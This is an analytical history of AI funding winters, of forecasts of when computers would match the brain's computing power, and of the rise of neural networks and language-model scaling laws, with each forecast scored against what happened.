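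A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of opinion in the field. About 27 per cent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Optimists were therefore a minority by then, but the survey came after several setbacks, so it is weak evidence of opinion in 1960. Most early publications gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one.

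But a promise can do damage without being widely shared. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Moravec later claimed that John McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky and McCarthy ran the laboratories that received most of the money, so their hopes mattered more to sponsors than the average researcher's.

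Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, he found only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computer speeds to an estimate of the brain's computing power. The expert-systems companies made much more modest promises, about costs and savings, and failed to keep them.

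Exaggeration alone does not explain a winter. Haigh points out that people in the same era also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases, and those fields eventually surpassed the predictions. Keeping a promise is not always enough either. The speech researchers met ARPA's targets in 1976 and still did not get their programme renewed. Overpromising seems most dangerous when a field has little else to show its sponsors.

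### Politics, sponsors and cheaper rivals

Changes in government policy explain the timing of the American cuts better than broken promises do. The first deadlines for Herbert Simon's predictions passed in 1967, and the laboratories kept their grants. But the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 changed the rules for all military research. Budget cuts and new priorities at DARPA had a similar effect in the late 1980s. American policy cannot explain, however, why British funders turned against AI or why private customers stopped buying expert systems.

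Haigh puts more weight on AI's dependence on a few sponsors. This explains why the field was vulnerable, but not why sponsors withdrew their money when they did. It also fits the 1980s less well, because AI then had support from several governments and hundreds of companies. But these sponsors were less independent than they looked, and sponsors who fund a field for the same reason can all lose interest together. Garvey argues that fear of Japan drove much of the public spending, including Europe's ESPRIT programme, worth $1.5 billion over five years. He describes how Feigenbaum praised the Fifth Generation project at its launch in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it.

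Cheaper alternatives hurt AI most when buyers could compare them with an AI product. Human translators were better value than translation programs in 1966, and ordinary workstations were better value than Lisp machines in 1987. Price had nothing to do with the Mansfield Amendment, and little to do with Lighthill's argument against a general science of AI.

No single cause fits every case. The closest to a common factor is that sponsors were paying mainly for what AI might do later, so they had little reason to keep funding it once they stopped expecting those results. This does not fit DEC, which kept using XCON because it saved money.

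### How much a few cases can show

Garvey writes that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts". By his count, two booms had ended in winters when he wrote in 2018, and a third was still under way. If each boom independently had a one-half chance of ending in a winter, two in a row would do so a quarter of the time, so this record is weak evidence that winters always follow booms. The evidence is weaker still by Haigh's count, because only one of the two booms led to a general winter.

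Counting four cases strengthens the evidence less than it seems to. Four out of four would happen only one time in sixteen if the cases were independent and each had a one-half chance, but the two extra cases, machine translation and neural networks, were parts of the first AI boom and relied on some of the same military sponsors. They are also on the list because they failed. A fair test would have to cover every branch of AI that attracted high hopes, including those that kept their funding.

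The evidence that AI winters recur at regular intervals is even weaker. If there were two winters rather than one, and they began in 1974 and 1987, they give only one interval of thirteen years, which is not enough to show a regular pattern.

The cases may also be too different to pool. On his *AI History Project* page, Haigh writes that what people have called AI has had very little continuity since the 1950s in its technologies, applications and funding sources. In *Communications of the ACM*, he contrasts twentieth-century AI, which was mostly academic, government-funded and rarely useful outside the laboratory, with twenty-first-century AI, which is mostly commercial, investor-funded and widely used. But both needed the fastest computers available, which makes AI expensive to keep going when sponsors leave.

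The historical record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely the next boom is to end in a winter, or when. It is more useful for identifying the conditions under which funding has collapsed: sponsors who could all leave for the same reason, payment for results not yet achieved, and products that cost more than the alternatives. Anyone can check a later boom for these conditions without assuming that AI moves in cycles.

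## 1976 to 2008: dates for matching the brain, from Moravec to Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, blamed AI's disappointments in the 1970s on weak computers, while most others who sought an explanation blamed the field's methods or its promises. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the machines in the leading laboratories were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system. Because these machines were too weak to try inefficient methods, researchers spent their effort looking for efficient ones, which might not exist. He compared them to people designing aircraft without a good engine. With enough power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and designers can then learn from aircraft that already work.

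One of Moravec's calculations started from vision. The eye handles about ten images a second, each with a million points, and he assumed that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations on each image, or 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the time, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. His other calculation, like von Neumann's, counted neurons. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off every thousandth of a second, the brain produces up to 4 × 10^13 bits of change per second, again about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

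He estimated that $1,000 would buy a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, bringing the total to $1 million by 1986. But by his own account, prices usually fell tenfold every five years, which would have left the total at $10 million in 1986.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted the whole argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, and that existing computers might manage it with the right programs. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one image as fully as the brain does. McCarthy argued that Moravec had already used several times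 that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it slowly. This was a strong reply to the claim that such solutions were already known, but a weaker one to Moravec's point about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained why he kept changing his predicted date for a computer that matched the brain. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings that might build one in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project and thought a supercomputer might be powerful enough in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he also doubted that anyone would pay for an AI supercomputer, so he began to ask when ordinary buyers could afford the necessary computing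 power.

### The retina calculation

Moravec also changed his method in the mid-1980s. Instead of counting neurons switching on and off, he looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers could already do with a program. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its best-known form:

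1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
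4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least secure. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10^13. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so with the more recent count of 86 billion for the brain, the same method gives slightly less than 10^12, about a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

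The journal printed readers' objections with Moravec's replies in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out that the retina is unusually regular and flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. By his counts, the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by that ratio implies that Moravec's estimate was too large, but Sandberg mistakenly thought it implied that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too small. He separately calculated a figure of 10^16 from the connections between columns of cortical cells.

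Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He agreed that the retina was untypical but did not know which way that biased the result. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue. But the retina has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without that constraint may do better.

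Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Researchers knew what such programs had to reproduce for the retina but not for most of the brain, so his figure was for computers running software that nobody yet knew how to write. Carlsmith used the retina again in 2020, with newer data.

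Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, which was a fairly cautious date. Machines available to individual AI researchers in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, so they needed between 17 and 18 doublings. They would reach the target in 2016 if speed doubled every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

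### Thirty years at one MIPS

The 1998 paper also gave a different explanation for AI's lean years. Researchers had been getting cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Laboratories used machines worth millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, take dictation and drive vehicles over long distances.

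Moravec's evidence was that particular abilities appeared at particular computer speeds. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. In 1976 the speech program Harpy recognised 1,011 words from five speakers. In 1992 Sphinx II, a speech program from Carnegie Mellon, recognised several thousand words from arbitrary speakers of English, using a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing hardware.

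Hanson, an economist, objected that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these fields obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the main lack was knowledge, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help there. The expert-systems boom supports Hanson's objection, since faster hardware could not keep XCON's rules up to date.

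Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, funders should dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with machines a hundred times more expensive would have enough in about year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, which implies that progress depends on the number of experiments people can run as well as on the speed of their machines. He still thought that computing power set the pace under the conditions of 1998.

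### Deep Blue as a measure of the brain

Moravec also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second with 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine positions as fast (200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second). This is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched.

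This is weak evidence for the estimate. Nobody had measured what fraction of the brain a player can use for chess, and Moravec gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth. If he had estimated the brain at 10^16, a fraction of one three-thousandth would have fitted just as well. Deep Blue also played by a method unlike Kasparov's, so we can't infer much from its speed about how much computing his brain did.

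Chess supports the narrower claim that when people know a method that improves with speed, faster hardware can greatly improve its results. Over forty years, chess programs went from playing terribly to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

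### Merkle's energy limit and Bostrom's range

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, used the brain's energy supply to limit how much computing it could do. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the fact that sending a nerve impulse takes energy. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a section of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle put the section's capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the effective voltage at 0.11 volts:

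energy per jump = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

The brain uses about 25 watts, and he assumed 10 of them go into computing. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per jump gives at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he noted that people can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and probably travels about 100 millimetres, so one jump corresponds to roughly one synapse.

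Merkle compared his energy estimate with two others. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second gave 10^16, and his version of the retina calculation gave 10^12 to 10^14. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16. The energy method is useful because it does not need a firing rate, the number that causes much of the spread in other estimates. But it limits only the number of signals, so if a synapse or dendrite does a lot of computing with each signal, the brain could perform far more operations than the method suggests.

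In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when computers would match it. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the low estimate. For the high one, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded this to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputer would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for machines of the same power.

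For software, Bostrom separately guessed that neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. His main reason was that the cortex seems to be a flexible, general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a few learning rules produce all the specialised parts of an adult cortex, researchers might need to discover only those rules. He doubted that back-propagation was the answer, because he thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

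### Kurzweil's separate dates for hardware and software

Ray Kurzweil did the most to make such forecasts famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing within about twenty years. By 2005 he was using 10^16, his estimate for reproducing the function of every brain region. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes his forecast that this amount of computing would cost $1,000 by around 2020.

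Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive some years after the hardware. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) explains, he called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He allowed the extra years for reverse-engineering the brain, arguing that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready on time.

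Kurzweil predicted that the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, would come in 2045. AI Impacts reconstructed his arithmetic. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's spending would therefore buy 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all human brains together at 10^16 each. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26, so each year's new computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. Kurzweil put the singularity at that point. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold advantage should be the threshold, or why matching all human brains every year would not already be profoundly disruptive.

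Kurzweil kept the same dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, again forecasting human-level AI by 2029, but he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 calculations per second. Discussing the book on Science Friday, he said about a trillion per second would be needed, which is a hundred times lower, though he may have misspoken.

### How detail raises the requirement

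In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, by then colleagues at Oxford, estimated what it would take to copy a particular brain in software, which they called whole brain emulation. The computing power required depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second for each part.

A model that treats groups of neurons as units might have 10^13 connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second, for a total of 10^15 operations a second. A model of the electrical activity inside neurons divides them into about 10^15 compartments. Each needs 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10^22 operations a second.

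The table also gives their dates for when $1 million would buy the required speed. They got the earlier dates by assuming that prices would fall as fast as supercomputer prices had, about tenfold every four years, and the later ones by assuming the slower trend for ordinary computers, about tenfold every six and a half years.

| What the model represents | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
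|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

AI Impacts (2015) notes that workshop participants thought the most plausible requirements were 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, which span a factor of ten million. Simplifying the neuron model can also reduce the computation needed. The standard biophysical model of a neuron needs about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 and reproduces at least as many kinds of firing behaviour.

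These figures are compatible with Moravec's 10^14, because he was estimating the computing needed to do the brain's work by any efficient method. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it can't tell which details are safe to leave out, and so must simulate many that may not matter. A later assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is 10^19 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, between the figures for simulating spikes and for simulating electrical activity inside neurons. Its earliest date for emulating a human brain is the mid-2040s.

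### What critics said and how the forecasters answered

Critics most often said that software was the bottleneck. The physicist and computer scientist Włodzisław Duch reminded Moravec in 1998 that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also emphasised speed, measured in logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it. He thought AI's hard problems were representing complex knowledge and finding the right structure for a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky later raised the same objection when criticising Moravec.

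Moravec answered that critics underrated scale. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers' computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. He also argued that evolution had found a path to intelligence through small, useful steps, so engineers could probably find one by trial and error. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that existing hardware might conceivably be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data a second.

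Merkle and Kurzweil both argued that the software could come from copying the brain. Merkle's 1989 newsgroup post, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, argued that engineers could work out what small parts of the brain do and connect the copies in the same pattern, even without understanding the pattern. In a passage reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain "an effective game plan". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he expected researchers to have done it by 2029. These arguments explain how the software could arrive, but they give little reason to expect it by a particular date. Even the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system was mapped long ago, still had no faithful simulation in 2020.

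Another objection was that neurons might compute more than forecasters assumed. Paul Hughes, another commenter on Moravec's paper, suggested that microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, take part in the brain's computing and would raise the computing power needed to match it at least a hundredfold. Duch saw no evidence for this, since all complex cells contain microtubules. Moravec's reply was stronger because it held even if neurons were complex. He had measured the output of the whole retina, so his 1,000 MIPS already included whatever its cells did to produce that output. This answers the objection for the retina, but leaves open Sandberg's question of whether other tissue does more computing in the same volume.

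Critics have also suspected forecasters of choosing dates they might live to see. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* summarises a 2024 interview in which Kurzweil, then 76, hinted at his own race against mortality. On Science Friday he said he based most of his predictions on a graph of how much computing a dollar buys. But his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain fell a hundredfold between 2005 and 2024 while his date for human-level AI stayed at 2029, so the graph alone cannot explain why the date didn't change. Moravec's dates fit the suspicion less well. He postponed them by decades as he revised his estimate and lost hope of a large project, and he published his reasons.

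### How the hardware dates turned out

Scoring the forecasts for $1,000 computers requires a recent price for computing, and the published figures differ. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book in *The Spectator*, wrote that a dollar bought about 48 billion computations per second. Kurzweil said 135 billion on the radio and half a trillion in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. The higher figures probably count the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips. Together, the figures suggest that $1,000 bought between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 operations per second in about 2024.

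| Forecast | Method | Operations per second | Predicted hardware parity | When such machines appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Vision and neuron count | About 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | 1986, for $1 million | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 | Before 2020 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy, synapses and retina | 10^13 to 10^16 | "Soon" | Early 2000s to 2011, in supercomputers |
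| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | Before 2030, for $1,000 | About 2024 |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower end | Moravec's retina estimate | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008, best supercomputer | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper end | Synapse count | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024, best supercomputer | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connection count | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 | Not by 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of brain regions | 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 | Not by 2024 |
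| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042, for $1 million | Not by 2024 |

Moravec's 1976 forecast was about 18 years too early. The best evidence for the price of computing is a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which in 2004 reached 10^13 operations per second for about $6 million, or 1.7 × 10^12 per million dollars. Moravec's later forecasts were right or slightly pessimistic, and both of Bostrom's ranges contained the actual date.

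Kurzweil's forecasts for 2020 failed by a wide margin. Even in 2024, $1,000 bought at most a twentieth of 10^16 computations per second. Honigmann's figure for 2005 is 12 million computations per second per dollar. To reach 10^16 for $1,000 by 2020, computing per dollar would have had to double every nine months from 2005. Based on the various figures for 2024, it doubled every 15 to 19 months between 2005 and 2024.

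These forecasters mostly predicted computer prices well, but they could have done so even with bad estimates of the brain. Their success with prices therefore doesn't test whether the brain estimates were correct.

### What the machines could do

The capability forecasts have a poorer record so far, although the most important ones are not yet due. Bostrom's guess that the brain's principles would be ready to copy by 2012 was wrong. He also made a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he put his own probability for this at less than 50 per cent. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Moravec expected machines to match people at everything, including movement and social skills, by about 2048.

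In October 2005 Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This is evidence against the view that intelligence follows automatically from speed. It is weaker evidence against Moravec, who had predicted in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He expected progress once AI researchers had that much computing power on their own desks, which they still lacked in 2005.

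## 1986 to 2020: neural networks return as computing gets cheaper

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed in 2005. The training method that would eventually use such speed was already 19 years old. Most of the people developing it worked outside the leading AI laboratories, and many avoided calling their work AI.

### How back-propagation works

After Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer networks, researchers knew that extra layers would help but had no good way to train them. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described one, called back-propagation. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It uses these calculations to adjust every weight to reduce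 the error.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, and then through a weight of 0.8 to the output. The output is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low if the right answer is 1. Raising the second weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.005, because the hidden unit's value is 0.5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.008, because the second weight multiplies the change by 0.8. The first weight therefore gets the larger correction. Adding 0.048 to the first weight and 0.03 to the second raises the output to about 0.455, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Real networks also pass each hidden unit's output through a curved function, because several layers that only multiply and add can do no more than one.

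In the backward pass, each layer's calculation reuses the results from the layer after it, so the pass takes only about twice as much computing as running the network forwards. Changing the weights one at a time to measure each one's effect would take a separate run for each weight. Rumelhart and colleagues stressed that the hidden units came to represent important features of the task. In a symbolic program, people had to choose those features.

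### Speech and cheques

Meanwhile, IBM was getting good results from a different kind of training. In the 1970s, it had set up a speech recognition group under Fred Jelinek because it wanted a new market for its mainframes. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, the group trained a hidden Markov model instead of writing rules of grammar. The model uses the probability that one word follows another to guess what a speaker said. If a sound fits "flour" and "flower" equally well and the previous word was "plain", the program chooses "flour" because "plain flour" is more common in the training text.

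The group's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, computing was cheap enough for veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams to sell software that used the same method to transcribe continuous speech on home computers.

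Neural networks had their first prominent success at Bell Labs, where researchers began training them in the mid-1980s to read handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service. The company NCR put the technology into its cheque readers in 1996. One of the developers, Yann LeCun, invented the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. This leaves far fewer weights to train, and a detector trained to find a vertical stroke in one corner can find it anywhere.

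IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, although ARPA had funded its own speech programme as AI research. Neural-network researchers also avoided the term, partly because of the stigma left by the winter and partly because specialists in symbolic AI still dominated the main AI societies. In 2011 the chair of the leading European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. Anyone who judged progress only by work called AI would have missed much of the work that led to the next boom.

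### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Their entry's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Some of the losing programs used specialised methods that researchers had refined for years.

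The Toronto team trained the network on two graphics processors, chips designed to draw video games by doing many similar calculations at once. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 33 per cent utilisation ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations in the network gives nearly the same answer. If one instruction counts as one operation, the job would have taken about 16,000 years at 1 MIPS, the power that Moravec said was available to a typical AI program until 1990, and more than 30 years on a researcher's 500-MIPS machine in 1998. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done the arithmetic in about four days, but nobody had yet collected a million labelled photographs, and few sponsors would have lent such a machine to a professor and two students.

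AlexNet supports Moravec's view that progress depends on the computing power researchers can afford to experiment with. It gives little support to his estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain, since its two chips had a combined peak speed of about a thirtieth of that. AlexNet also answers Bostrom's 1998 concern that back-propagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, since it had 650,000. Its designers expected faster chips and more data alone to improve the results.

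### How much the hardware contributed

In 2018 OpenAI compared the training compute of well-known AI results and found that it had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about sixfold. Specialised chips helped, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

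In an addendum, OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that, until 2012, the compute used for prominent machine learning results had doubled about every two years, with little difference during the AI winters. This is only weak evidence against the idea that technical progress stops when funding does, because the sample consists of prominent results. The number of experiments could have fallen sharply without changing the size of the biggest ones. This selection may also explain why OpenAI found steady growth over decades in which, by Moravec's account, the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly changed.

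Methods also improved, so the same result could be reached with less computation. This is called algorithmic progress. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a network design called the Transformer beat a three-year-old system at translating English into French, using 61 times less training compute. Efficiency therefore doubled about every six months, faster than chips have usually improved. Translation was one of the quicker cases, and for one standard of image recognition, efficiency doubled every 17 months.

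Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, nevertheless gave computation most of the credit in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress levels off, and a general method that can use much more computation overtakes these programs. He cited search in chess, search and self-play in Go, statistical methods in speech recognition, and neural networks in computer vision.

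A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolution into image networks because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this would multiply the cost of training. People also designed each network's structure and assembled its data, so he thought human ingenuity was still needed, but for different parts of the work. He added that progress in chips was slowing, that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts while a brain needs 20, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs.

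Brooks was right about convolution, which Sutton himself lists among the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep. But a single assumption about images takes much less work to supply and maintain than XCON's 6,200 rules about one company's products, and people can label photographs without being experts in vision. Sutton oversimplifies the history of speech recognition. He writes that statistical methods won the competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, but the winner, Harpy, owed much of its success to a restricted grammar. His best evidence is IBM's system, which was developed outside the DARPA programme.

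Sutton's claim covers only methods that can keep using more computation, mainly search and learning, so it does not apply to the expert systems of the 1980s. It is also little help in predicting when someone will invent such a method.

### Scaling laws

For language, researchers could soon measure what extra computation bought. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts: the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model of the best size for its budget, with enough data, the formula is:

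loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. With a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day, the loss is about 3.76, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 2.3 per cent. With a thousand times more compute, the loss is 2.66 and the probability is 7 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, because 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20.

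Progress at this rate is expensive but predictable. In 1973, McCarthy could not tell British funders when AI research would produce useful results, but a laboratory with a scaling law could estimate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss before paying for it. The formula does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually.

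They recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and training tokens should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

They tested this on two models with about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

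A training program usually makes smaller adjustments as a run goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so a model they measured partway through had not yet received its finest adjustments and looked worse than one whose schedule ended at that point. This led the team to underestimate what shorter training could achieve and, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, contributed to the advice to put more into model size.

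Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula of the form:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. E is the uncertainty in the text that no model could remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a balance between model size and data, in which a model that is too small cannot represent what it would otherwise learn from more data, and one that is too large for its data has undertrained weights.

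The Chinchilla result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train small models far past that ratio because these models are cheaper to run. Later work cited in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the best ratio also depends on the quality of the text.

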